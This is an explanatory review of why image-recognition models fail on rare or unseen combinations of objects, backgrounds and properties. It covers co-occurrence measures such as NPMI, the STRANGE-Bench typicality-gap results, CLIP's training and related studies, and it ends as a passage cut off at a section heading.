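# Why deep vision models fail on rare combinations of objects, and when compositional representations help

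## What a rare combination is and how rarity is measured

Image-recognition models learn to name objects from large collections of labelled photographs. Some things often appear together in those photographs, such as cows with grass, trains with rails, and toasters with microwaves. A model trained on them can score very well on similar photographs and still misidentify a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings. Compositional generalisation, also called combinatorial generalisation, is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

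*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, produced for three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a beach scene, its five strongest labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

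Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence. The paper's main evidence comes from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained to recognize 15 kinds of animal at ten locations misclassified 19% of images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places, even with most of the background removed.

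### What an image model learns from

An image enters a model as a long list of pixel values. A network called the encoder, or backbone, turns this list into a shorter list of numbers, the image's features. A classification head then turns the features into a score for each possible label. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the correct labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over all training images. If nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, features that respond to grass help reduce the error on cows, and errors on the few cows on beaches add little to the average.

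Researchers often test what an encoder's features contain by freezing the encoder and training only a linear probe, a classifier that scores each label by a weighted sum of the features. If the probe can pick out the cows, the features hold that information in an easily readable form. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions, classifies in much the same way. Its second encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into the weights of the linear classifier. A decoder turns features back into an image.

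Researchers usually test a trained model in-distribution, on images with the same mix of combinations as the training images. Cows on beaches are then as rare in the test as they were in training, so a model can fail on all of them with almost no effect on its score.

### Objects, backgrounds and properties

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) observe in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that the field has no agreed definition of combinatorial generalisation. They separate new combinations of features from new combinations of objects. A model trained on blue circles and red squares faces a new combination of features when it is shown a blue square. Going from two stacked blocks to three is a new combination of objects. For recognition in photographs, it also helps to treat the background separately, which gives three cases that papers often merge.

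A combination can be two objects in the same image. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare skateboards pictured with a person, the usual pairing, and skateboards pictured with a cat. The skateboard and the cat normally occupy different parts of the image, so an experimenter can cut out either one, paste in another object, or draw a box around each and score them separately.

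A combination can also pair an object with a background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over all images with the same background and found that railway tracks led CLIP to predict "locomotive" and "bullet train" even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains. A background surrounds the object and has no outline, and traces of it, such as the lighting, remain after cropping.

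A rare combination can also involve the properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that trains on yellow apples and green bananas and must then recognise a green apple. Cropping doesn't help here because the green and the apple are in the same pixels, so the network has to separate them in its features. A method that works well for skateboards and cats may therefore do nothing for green apples, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other without further experiments.

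### Rare is not the same as absent

A combination of objects can be scarce in the training images or missing from them. If it is scarce, an engineer can copy the few examples or give them more weight. If it is missing, there are no examples to copy or reweight, so the model can answer correctly only by using what it learned about the individual objects.

A part of a combination can also be missing from the training data, which is a separate problem. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how models perform when the make-up of the data shifts, distinguishes attributes that are unevenly distributed or correlated with a label from attributes that never occur in training. The camera-trap experiment above partly involves this problem, because the animals at the new locations were familiar species but the backgrounds were new. The jump from 19% to 41% therefore does not isolate the effect of combining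 a known animal with a known place.

Camposampiero and colleagues define a test as compositional when none of its combinations appear in the training set, so a small blue cube counts as a test case only if its probability in training is zero. They also consider how close the nearest training example is to the test object. Suppose size, shape and colour all matter. The training set might lack small blue cubes but still contain small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls, each of which shares two properties with the test object. A harder version removes every small cube, every blue cube and every small blue object, so that no training image shares more than one property with the small blue cube. A model that had learned "small cube" as a single unit could pass the easier test but not the harder one.

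Tests on "unseen combinations" can differ greatly in difficulty from one paper to another. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. Almost every model reached perfect accuracy in-distribution, but none could properly handle property values that were missing from training. Accuracy on new combinations fell in between, and in most cases it rose with the number of properties that test objects shared with training objects.

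### The grid of combinations

A grid shows these distinctions, with the values of one concept as rows, the values of another as columns, and one combination in each cell. In this small invented example, every shape appears in training with two colours and every colour with two shapes.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | training | training | held out | held out |
| Square | held out | training | training | held out |
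| Triangle | held out | held out | training | training |
| Star | training | held out | held out | training |

The cells marked "held out" are combinations that never appear in training, although both of their parts do. Coverage is the share of cells that appear in training, here 8 of 16, or 50%.

Real images vary in far more than two ways. With *k* concepts that take *n* values each, the number of combinations is *n* multiplied by itself *k* times:

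$$|\mathcal{C}| = n^k$$

Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 combinations. Adding four more concepts with ten values each, such as size, material, background and lighting, brings the total to a million. Uselis and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the concept space, and give "a pink cat on the moon" as an example of a combination that nobody will collect photographs of.

Coverage also falls when the number of concepts stays at two but each concept has more values. If each shape appears with only two colours, coverage is 50% for four shapes and four colours but 2% for a hundred of each. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) bases its experiments on the number of values per concept and the number of combinations that training includes for each value.

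### PMI and NPMI

A grid with filled and empty cells suits experiments in which researchers chose the training images. In photographs from the web, rarity is nearly always a matter of degree, so researchers need a score for how unusual a pair is.

The most obvious measure of rarity, a count of the images that contain both objects, is misleading when one of the objects is itself uncommon. Toasters appear in few photographs, so a toaster has a low count with any other object, even those it usually appears with. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, point out that the members of infrequent pairs are often infrequent themselves, and that earlier work had shown CLIP to be less accurate on infrequent concepts. If a model did badly on pairs with low counts, it would therefore be unclear whether the pairing or the individual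 object was the cause.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance, if each turned up independently of the other:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of images that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*,*b*) the share that contain both. PMI is zero when the pair occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, and each further unit means a doubling. It has no fixed upper or lower limit, which makes it awkward to compare a common object with a rare one. The normalised version, NPMI, divides by the largest value that a pair of that frequency could reach:

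$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)}{-\log_2 p(a,b)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 for two things that only appear together, is 0 for two that occur independently, and approaches -1 for two that almost never appear together.

In an invented dataset of 100,000 images, 200 contain a toaster, 1,500 contain a microwave and 12,000 contain a car. If toasters and microwaves appeared independently, they would share 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.015 = 3 images. They share 90, which is 30 times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 30, or about 4.91. Dividing by -log₂ 0.0009, which is about 10.12, gives an NPMI of roughly 0.485. Toasters and cars would be expected to share 24 images by chance, but they share 6, a quarter as many, so their PMI is -2 and their NPMI is about -0.14.

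| Partner of the toaster | Images with the partner | Images with both | Chance predicts | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 1,500 | 90 | 3 | 4.91 | 0.485 |
| Person | 45,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hair dryer | 150 | 6 | 0.3 | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Car | 12,000 | 6 | 24 | -2 | -0.14 |

Microwaves and people both have a raw count of 90, but only the microwave is a typical companion. Hair dryers and cars both have a count of 6, which is more than chance would predict for one and less for the other.

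Both scores become unreliable when counts are small. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, warns that very rare events tend to get very high PMI. Suppose that a waffle iron appears in only 10 of the 100,000 images, one of them with a toaster. Its PMI with the toaster is 5.64, higher than the microwave's, because of a single photograph. Normalising helps here, since the NPMI is only 0.34. It does not fix negative scores, which the appendix describes as untrustworthy without enormous amounts of data. If no image contained both the toaster and the hair dryer, that would mean very little, because chance predicted less than one such image. PMI also has no finite value for any pair with a count of zero, because the formula would require the logarithm of zero.

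Measured rarity also depends on what is counted. Gairola and colleagues use COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories. They count a pair once per image, regardless of how many of each object appear or where. Toaster and microwave are a typical pair, toaster and car are an atypical one, and toaster and giraffe never occur together. Qu and Xie use LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Most of these have no object labels, so Qu and Xie count words in the captions instead. After they dropped every word with a frequency of 10,000 or less, 21,718 words remained, which can form about 236 million pairs. Captions leave things out, though, so a pair missing from the captions may well be present in the images.

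### Two ways to test a model

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one of two designs.

In a controlled grid, the experimenter knows every property of every image, removes chosen combinations of properties from the training set and tests the model on them. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), for example, 20% of the combinations form the test set, and the models train on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest. The main strength of this design is that the test combinations are certain to be new to the model, as long as it had no earlier training on other images. The experimenter also controls coverage, the share of combinations included in training, so a drop in accuracy can be traced to it.

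Grid datasets are less realistic than photographs. Every property in each image has to be known, so most of the images show simple rendered or staged objects with a handful of concepts. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values leaves out how attributes attach to objects and how objects relate to one another, both of which are common in photographs. Good results on a grid show that a method can combine parts under those conditions, but they provide little evidence about how it will perform on real scenes such as kitchens.

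The other design ranks realistic scenes by typicality. Gairola and colleagues pick a target category and sort its possible partners by NPMI. Each image in one test group contains at least one partner from the top fifth and none from the bottom fifth; the other group is the reverse. The typicality gap is the model's score on the first group minus its score on the second. This method works with any finished model and on real photographs. But every atypical partner had to occur with the target at least once in the training images and once in the test images, so the gap covers rare pairs but not absent ones. With unedited photographs, the experimenter also cannot change the number of partners around the target while keeping their typicality the same, and unusual scenes may differ from usual ones in other ways, such as the target's size or how much of it is hidden.

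Generated scenes avoid part of this problem. STRANGE-Bench, a synthetic test set by Gairola and colleagues, includes pairs that never occur together in COCO. Qu and Xie also generate images, and in a separate test they paste a small picture of a second object into a real photograph. The pasted picture looks out of place and may cover the target, but this is equally true of typical and atypical partners, so comparing the two is still informative.

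Image generators are trained on ordinary combinations, so they may draw strange ones badly in fully generated images. Gairola and colleagues had people list the objects in 200 scenes from an early version of their test set. Participants named the target in 98.3% of the scenes where it was the only object, and in 97.3% of those where it appeared with things it never accompanies in COCO. The target was therefore probably recognisable, but the images could still have flaws that disrupt a network without affecting a person.

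A pair of objects that never appears together in COCO, such as a toaster and a giraffe, may still appear together in the two billion web images used to train a larger model. For such models, a low NPMI in COCO suggests that the pair is unusual but doesn't prove that it is new.

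## How recognition models come to rely on co-occurring objects

A blurred brown shape in a meadow is more likely to be a cow than the same shape on a beach. A model that takes the meadow into account will make fewer mistakes as long as new photographs resemble the ones in its training set, but relying on the meadow can lead to mistakes when they don't.

### Why training rewards the use of context

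Take an invented collection of 200,000 photographs, half of which contain a cow. Before anyone looks at a particular photograph, the odds of a cow are even. An indistinct brown shape with four legs appears in 80% of the photographs with a cow and in 10% of the others, so the shape alone favours "cow" by 8 to 1. Grass appears in 90% of the photographs with a cow and 10% of the rest, which multiplies the odds by 9. A beach appears in 1% and 30%, which divides the odds by 30. If the shape and the background are independent of each other within each half of the collection, the factors multiply:

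$$\text{odds of a cow} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{factor for the animal's pixels} \times \text{factor for the background}$$

On grass, the odds are 1 × 8 × 9 = 72 to 1, which is a confidence of 72/73, or about 99%. With the same animal pixels on a beach, the odds are 8/30, or about 0.27 to 1, which is a confidence of 21%.

A count of the photographs that contain the brown shape gives the same result.

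| Background | With a cow | Without a cow | Share with a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 72,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Beach | 800 | 3,000 | 21% |

The correct answer for this collection is therefore 21%. A model that ignored the background would give 89% (8 to 1) everywhere, so it would label all 3,800 beach photographs "cow" and be wrong about 3,000 of them. A model that used the background would label none of them "cow" and be wrong about only 800. Both models would make the same 1,000 mistakes on grass, so training favours the one that uses the background.

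Now suppose we run the trained model on photographs from a seaside farm, where a beach is equally common with and without a cow. The beach is no longer evidence about whether a cow is present, so the correct confidence returns to 89%. The model still gives 21% because its weights encode how often cows and beaches appeared together in the training photographs.

This explains errors on blurred or half-hidden animals better than errors on clear ones. If the animal were in plain view and its pixels favoured "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the beach would reduce the odds to 33 to 1, and the correct confidence would still be 97%. A model that misses a clearly visible cow is therefore giving the background more weight than its training data justify, or has learned too little about cows. Training can also cause the second fault, because once the background predicts most labels, the network has few errors left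 from which to learn what the animal itself looks like. Researchers call this use of the background in place of the animal a shortcut.

### Erasing and pasting objects

Some of the earlier evidence came from edited photographs. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from COCO images, used a second network to fill the holes with plausible background, and compared a classifier's scores on the edited versions. A keyboard classifier should score a desk higher with the keyboard present and the monitors erased than with the monitors present and the keyboard erased. For one photograph, it gave 1.99 to the version with the keyboard and 4.67 to the version without it.

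Across all 80 categories, the classifier failed a strict version of this check in 34% of cases. For computer mice, it failed in over 90% of cases, even though its average precision for mice on ordinary test images was 0.88 out of 1, a score that alone would give an engineer no reason to suspect a problem.

Shetty and colleagues also tested a network that assigns a category to every pixel. Erasing a car noticeably changed the region labelled as road in 21% of images and the region labelled as sidewalk in 22%. The network also labelled sidewalks less accurately in unedited photographs without cars, where the overlap between predicted and true sidewalk was 0.40, compared with 0.67 in photographs with cars. Some of the dependencies they found were harmless. For example, erasing a plant often made the network relabel its pot as a trash can, which an empty pot resembles.

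In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects into photographs. One of the strongest detectors of the time missed an elephant at many positions in a living room and labelled it a chair at another. Adding the elephant also changed the detector's output for other objects. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

The cause of errors is less clear in experiments that paste objects into images than in the erasure experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and checked whether the detector still found the original objects. By a fairly loose standard, its output changed substantially at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the others. Much of the effect therefore came from objects hiding one another. Errors also appeared when they copied an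 object to another place in the same photograph, which adds no unfamiliar category. The possible causes they list include context, hard pasted edges, and the mixing of features from neighbouring regions.

### The typicality gap in COCO photographs

The networks in both 2018 papers are now out of date. Gairola and colleagues describe a common assumption that better architectures and more data would solve the problem, and they tested it on eleven models from five families:

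- Co-DINO, a detector that learns from boxes drawn around labelled objects
- Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts category names as text
- DINOv3, an encoder trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images
- CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP
- LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images

They sorted the possible partners of each COCO category by NPMI, the co-occurrence score, and compared photographs with typical and atypical partners. The first sort produced 3,501 typical photographs and 389 atypical ones. They then cut the typical group to 465 so that each target category had about the same number of images in both groups. They excluded 16 of the 80 categories because the validation set contained no usable atypical images of them.

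Every gap they report for these photographs is positive.

| Model | Measure | Typicality gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L backbone | AP | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B backbone | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, linear probe | F1 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | AP | 9.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | mAP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | mAP | 11.0 |

Average precision (AP) measures how well a model finds objects without raising false alarms, over a range of confidence thresholds, and mAP is its mean over categories. F1 balances missed labels against false ones at a single threshold. Because the measures differ, the table can't be used to rank the families against each other. The two Co-DINO models can be compared, and the one with the larger backbone, Swin-L, has the smaller gap.

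The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Gairola and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 Co-DINO with five definitions of "typical" and "atypical". The gap was 9.2 points when they split the partners into halves, 3.9 for the top and bottom 30%, 9.2 for the top and bottom fifths, and 4.9 for the top and bottom tenths. The most extreme split did not show the widest gap, as would be expected if typicality alone drove the result. Noise is a likely reason, since 28 of the 64 remaining categories have fewer than three atypical photographs in the main split. But the gap was positive for all five definitions and for all eight training recipes they compared this way.

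COCO supplied both the photographs and the typicality scores, which is another possible weakness. Gairola and colleagues therefore recalculated NPMI from Objects365, a separate collection with 1.7 million annotated training images, and used the new scores to split the COCO photographs again. The gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained for every model they retested. It fell from 9.2 to 8.1 points for the ResNet-50 Co-DINO and from 5.5 to 3.7 for a DINOv3 model fully fine-tuned on COCO.

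### Building scenes that photographs cannot supply

Nearly half of all category pairs never appear together in COCO's validation photographs. STRANGE-Bench, the generated test set, covers many of these missing pairs with 5,523 scenes, each containing a target object and up to five partner objects.

To make a scene, a program picks a target object and a set of partner objects. The partners are either all typical or all atypical, both of the target and of one another. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, arranges the objects in a layout and writes a caption that gives each one's position. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then renders the caption up to three times, stopping once the segmentation model SAM3 detects every requested object.

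An unrequested object could spoil the comparison, for example by adding something that usually appears with the target to an atypical scene. Gairola and colleagues therefore discard any image in which Grounding DINO detects extra or duplicate objects. They then use SAM3 and another detector, OWLv2, to find anything it missed. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes entered the benchmark. For a given number of partners, the benchmark has as many typical scenes as atypical ones, and their median object sizes differ by less than 0.7% of the image area. Scenes without partners are less well matched, because the target covers about 3% more of the image on a natural background than on an unusual one.

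The Grounding DINO model that screens the scenes is also one of the tested models, which probably inflates its scores. The atypical scenes also mix rare pairs with absent ones. Depending on the number of partners, between 39% and 64% of their target-partner pairs never occur together in COCO's training images, so a gap on these scenes cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of complete absence.

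Another group of 466 scenes is meant to contain only pairs that are absent from COCO. Very common targets, such as people and cars, have too few such partners, so the program adds rare partners as well. About 84% of the scenes contain only absent pairs. Many of the pairs in this group are also unusual outside COCO, and 36.4% never occur together in Objects365.

### How the gap grows with the number of partners

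For several models, the gap widens as scenes contain more objects, most of all for the DINOv3 classifier that Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO.

| Partners | Fine-tuned DINOv3, typical (F1) | Fine-tuned DINOv3, atypical (F1) | DINOv3 gap | Co-DINO ResNet-50 gap (AP) | Grounding DINO gap (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | -0.7 | 2.9 | -0.1 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
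| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

In the first row, the target is alone and only the background varies between natural and unusual. This makes almost no difference to the fine-tuned DINOv3's score. Adding four typical partners lowers the score by less than three points, so crowding alone is not a serious problem. Adding four atypical partners lowers it by 44 points. These scores count all the objects in a scene, so they also include errors on the partners.

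The two detectors lose much less. One plausible reason is that a detector scores separate regions of an image, whereas this classifier labels the whole image at once. The detectors also learned from boxes marking each object, while the classifier had only a list of the objects present. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so it can't show which of them matters.

When Gairola and colleagues froze DINOv3 and trained only a linear probe on COCO labels, the gap rose from 10.8 points without partners to 37.2 with four. Much of the gap comes from the probe. When they retrained it on images with extra objects pasted in, leaving the encoder unchanged, the average gap over zero to four partners fell from 23.9 points to between 6 and 9. The features must have already contained a good deal of usable information about objects in unusual combinations. Training on ordinary photographs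 did little to make the probe separate that information from the cues provided by objects that usually appear together.

LLaVA-OneVision had smaller gaps, which did not grow with the number of partners. Its result is hard to compare with the others because the model had to name the objects it found, a program matched those names to COCO's categories, and the score was an F1 averaged over categories.

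NPMI ignores how objects are arranged, but models might also depend on familiar arrangements, such as a rider above a horse. Gairola and colleagues looked for this with the linear probe on scenes with one partner. The correlation between how varied a pair's usual arrangement is and how often the probe recognised the target was -0.09, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the benchmark gave 0.10. Neither result rules out a small effect.

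### More data and larger models

The model families differ in training data, size and method all at once. In an appendix, Gairola and colleagues use the average gap on STRANGE-Bench to try to separate the effect of data from that of size.

| Comparison | What increases | Change in average gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP to OpenCLIP | Images, from 400 million to 2 billion | 10.8 to 14.7 |
| DINOv1 to DINOv2 to DINOv3 | Images, from ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million to 142 million to 1.7 billion | 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 |
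| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | Network size | 16.5 to 11.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S to ViT-H+ | Network size | 28.1 to 19.8 |

Models trained on more data had wider gaps, and larger networks had narrower ones. The size comparisons are more convincing because the training images are the same within each comparison. In the data comparisons, the images also come from different collections, and the three DINO versions differ in their training methods. The data comparisons therefore show that the gap can be wider with a thousand times as many images, but not that the extra images caused it.

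More data may not help either. If a collection grows tenfold but cows remain thirty times less likely than other subjects to appear on beaches, the best estimate of the probability that the blurred shape is a cow is still 21%. The additional photographs only make that estimate more precise. They would help if they changed the proportions or improved the network's ability to recognise cows from their own pixels.

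Larger networks only partly solve the problem. OpenCLIP improved by 11.4 points up to the middle-sized ViT-L/14, but the much larger ViT-H/14 added only another 0.4. On the scenes built from object pairs absent in COCO, the DINOv3 probe's score rose from 19.0 with the smallest network to 52.8 with the largest, but the largest network still does poorly on objects that people recognise easily.

### Whether unusual scenes are simply harder

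If the typicality gap came only from small, hidden or badly drawn targets, people would struggle with the unusual scenes too.

Volunteers who listed the objects in 200 generated scenes named the target only one percentage point less often when it appeared with objects it never accompanies in COCO than when it appeared alone. On the same scenes, the fine-tuned DINOv3's recall fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Badly drawn targets would have lowered the results of both the volunteers and the model, so poor drawing can explain at most a small part of the model's 31-point drop.

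The scenes with partners contain more objects as well as more unusual ones, which confounds the test. The earlier results by number of partners largely address this, because the same classifier loses under three points when the additional objects are typical. Another limitation is that the volunteers saw an early version of the benchmark, which had weaker screening than the released one.

Gairola and colleagues rendered some of the captions again with a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as a partial check for flaws that only a network would detect. With three partners, Co-DINO's gap increased from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. Each group had only 67 scenes, so these shifts may be noise, but the gap appeared with both generators.

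None of this applies directly to the COCO photographs, which had no human comparison. The gaps of 5 to 11 points found there may therefore be partly due to ordinary difficulty, such as small or partly hidden targets. The photographs are weaker evidence than the generated scenes that context causes errors, but they give a better idea of how large the problem is in everyday images.

### Robots that carry out the familiar task

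A similar failure occurs in robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested four published policies in a simulated kitchen. The policies' average success rates ranged from 88.8% to 97.4% on six pairings of object and destination from the training demonstrations, and from 2.0% to 50.9% on five new pairings of the same objects and destinations. When instructed to put the wine bottle on the stove, the policy π0.5 put it on the rack, as in one of its demonstrations. In 38.4% of its attempts at new pairings, π0.5 carried out a demonstrated task with the right object and the wrong destination. Not all failures followed familiar pairings; another policy, π0, completed no recognisable task in 38.1% of its attempts. Yang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on demonstrations in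 which the cube's colour always matched the plate's. With standard training, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at matching pairs and 9 of 60 at mixed ones. The cube's colour was enough to predict the correct plate in every demonstration, so training never penalised the policy for ignoring the plate named in the instruction.

### Multimodal language models

There is less evidence on large commercial models, and it is less specific. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of 4,698 multiple-choice questions about generated images that conflict with common sense. Five experts checked the images and questions and removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The best closed model answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96% for people.

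Only part of that difference concerns object combinations. Some scenes put things in the wrong place, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, but others show a black banana or a burning ice cube. The questions also test more than recognition, since they cover counting, spatial relations and whether an object is counterintuitive. Without matching questions about ordinary scenes, we can't tell how much of the 40% error rate comes from the strangeness of the images.

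Gairola and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an extra judge of image quality. It found the target identifiable in 99.4% of 330 generated scenes, typical and atypical combined. But it only had to check objects that were already annotated, which is easier than naming them unprompted, the task at which the fine-tuned DINOv3 failed.

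## Whether image-text pretraining solves the problem

CLIP and similar models learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which show many more objects in many more settings than COCO's roughly 117,000 annotated training images of 80 kinds of object. The typicality gaps that Gairola and colleagues measured for CLIP and OpenCLIP on COCO photographs suggest that these models still do not reliably recognise a cow wherever it stands. But researchers who have compared CLIP's errors with its training data disagree about how much unfamiliar combinations matter. One group found almost no penalty for combinations that never occurred in training, while another found that accuracy falls steadily as a pair becomes more unusual.

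### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI's method needs no category labels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 images per query.

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. At each training step, the encoders process a batch of *N* images and their captions. The training program compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768,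 so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The similarities become probabilities through this formula, in which *s*(*x*,*t*) is the similarity of image *x* and text *t*:

$$p(t_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s(x,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(x,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is a number that training also adjusts. The smaller it is, the more a slight lead in similarity counts.

The same formula turns CLIP into a classifier. In place of the captions, an engineer supplies one prompt per category, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a horse", and takes the most probable one as the label. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the test dataset. OpenAI's best model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, as many as an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Putting "a photo of a" before the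 category name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different prompts raised it by another 3.5.

The labels' probabilities add up to 1, so one label can gain probability only if others lose it. Radford and colleagues did not let the temperature τ fall below 0.01. At that value, a label whose similarity to the image is 0.03 higher than another's is *e*³, or about 20, times as probable. A second object that shifts the image's vector slightly can therefore change the label.

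This procedure doesn't force CLIP to distinguish a cow from the meadow around it. If only one caption in the batch mentions either, CLIP can match the image to its caption from the grass alone. Training penalises this shortcut only when the batch also contains a caption about a meadow without a cow, or a cow somewhere else. Large batches make that more likely, but the captions still reflect what people photograph.

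### Red badgers and straw bathtubs

An early test gave some grounds for optimism. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, combined 1,000 ImageNet category names with 140 adjectives and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 combinations. Human reviewers kept only pictures in which they could recognise both the object and the attribute. Abbasi and colleagues then searched four large families of training data and dropped any pair whose two words appeared in the same caption, even if the adjective described something else. They also removed pictures that closely resembled a training image. About 21,000 pairs remained, including a red badger, a purple crayfish and a straw bathtub.

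Each CLIP model had to choose the correct pair for a picture from 21,000 options. A model trained on LAION images was right 64.6% of the time, and OpenAI's model with the same architecture was right 52.3% of the time. Two models trained on smaller collections reached 26.6% and 12.2%, though they also had a different architecture. More data did not always help. A model trained on a filtered version of one collection did better than one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images.

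Guessing would succeed about once in 21,000 attempts, so these models can clearly combine a familiar adjective with a familiar noun. The test does not measure how much novelty lowered their accuracy, because it has no matching set of familiar pairs, such as brown badgers. OpenAI's training data are also private, so nobody could check that the pairs were new to its model. And the test concerns the properties of single objects, such as a straw bathtub, so it does not show whether an unusual neighbouring object would mislead the model.

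### Combinations that never occurred in training

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested combinations of objects in real photographs, using material from COCO and Flickr. In their retrieval tasks, the model receives a caption and ranks photographs by similarity, or receives a photograph and ranks captions. Recall@10 is the share of attempts that place a correct match among the first ten.

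The study took 945 nouns from the test captions and counted how often each object occurred in the training data. An object was considered present in a training image only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. A test sample was considered a new combination if each of its objects occurred somewhere in training but no training image contained all of them.

To predict recall, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For a sample *x* with *n* objects, it is

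$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where *f*(*o*) is the number of training images that contain object *o*. They chose it on the assumption that the model recognises each object separately, so that the chance of finding the right picture is the product of the chances for the individual objects. Under this formula, the rarest object matters most. If one object occurs in 100,000 images and another in 1,000, the geometric mean is 10,000. A thousand more images of the rare object raise it to about 14,100, but a thousand more of the common one raise it only to about 10,050.

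One study tested eleven CLIP models trained on five collections. The share of new combinations depends on the collection and on the direction of the search.

| Training collection | Image encoders tested | New combinations, caption to photograph | New combinations, photograph to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 97.8% |
| CC-12M | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | 31.2% | 95.8% |
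| YFCC-15M | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 22.1% | 89.6% |
| SynthCI-30M (generated images) | ViT-B/16 | 35.8% | 96.7% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | 17.3% | 89.0% |

Recall on new combinations was close to recall on known ones when the models searched for photographs, and slightly lower but still high when they searched for captions. In both kinds of search, recall rose roughly linearly with the average frequency of the objects and flattened only near 100%. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns each object independently of the objects it usually appears with, and they advise people who assemble training data to balance how often each object occurs.

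The first part of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their prediction uses the frequencies of single objects but not how often pairs of those objects appeared together, so the good fit does not rule out that pair frequency also matters.

### Accuracy that follows PMI

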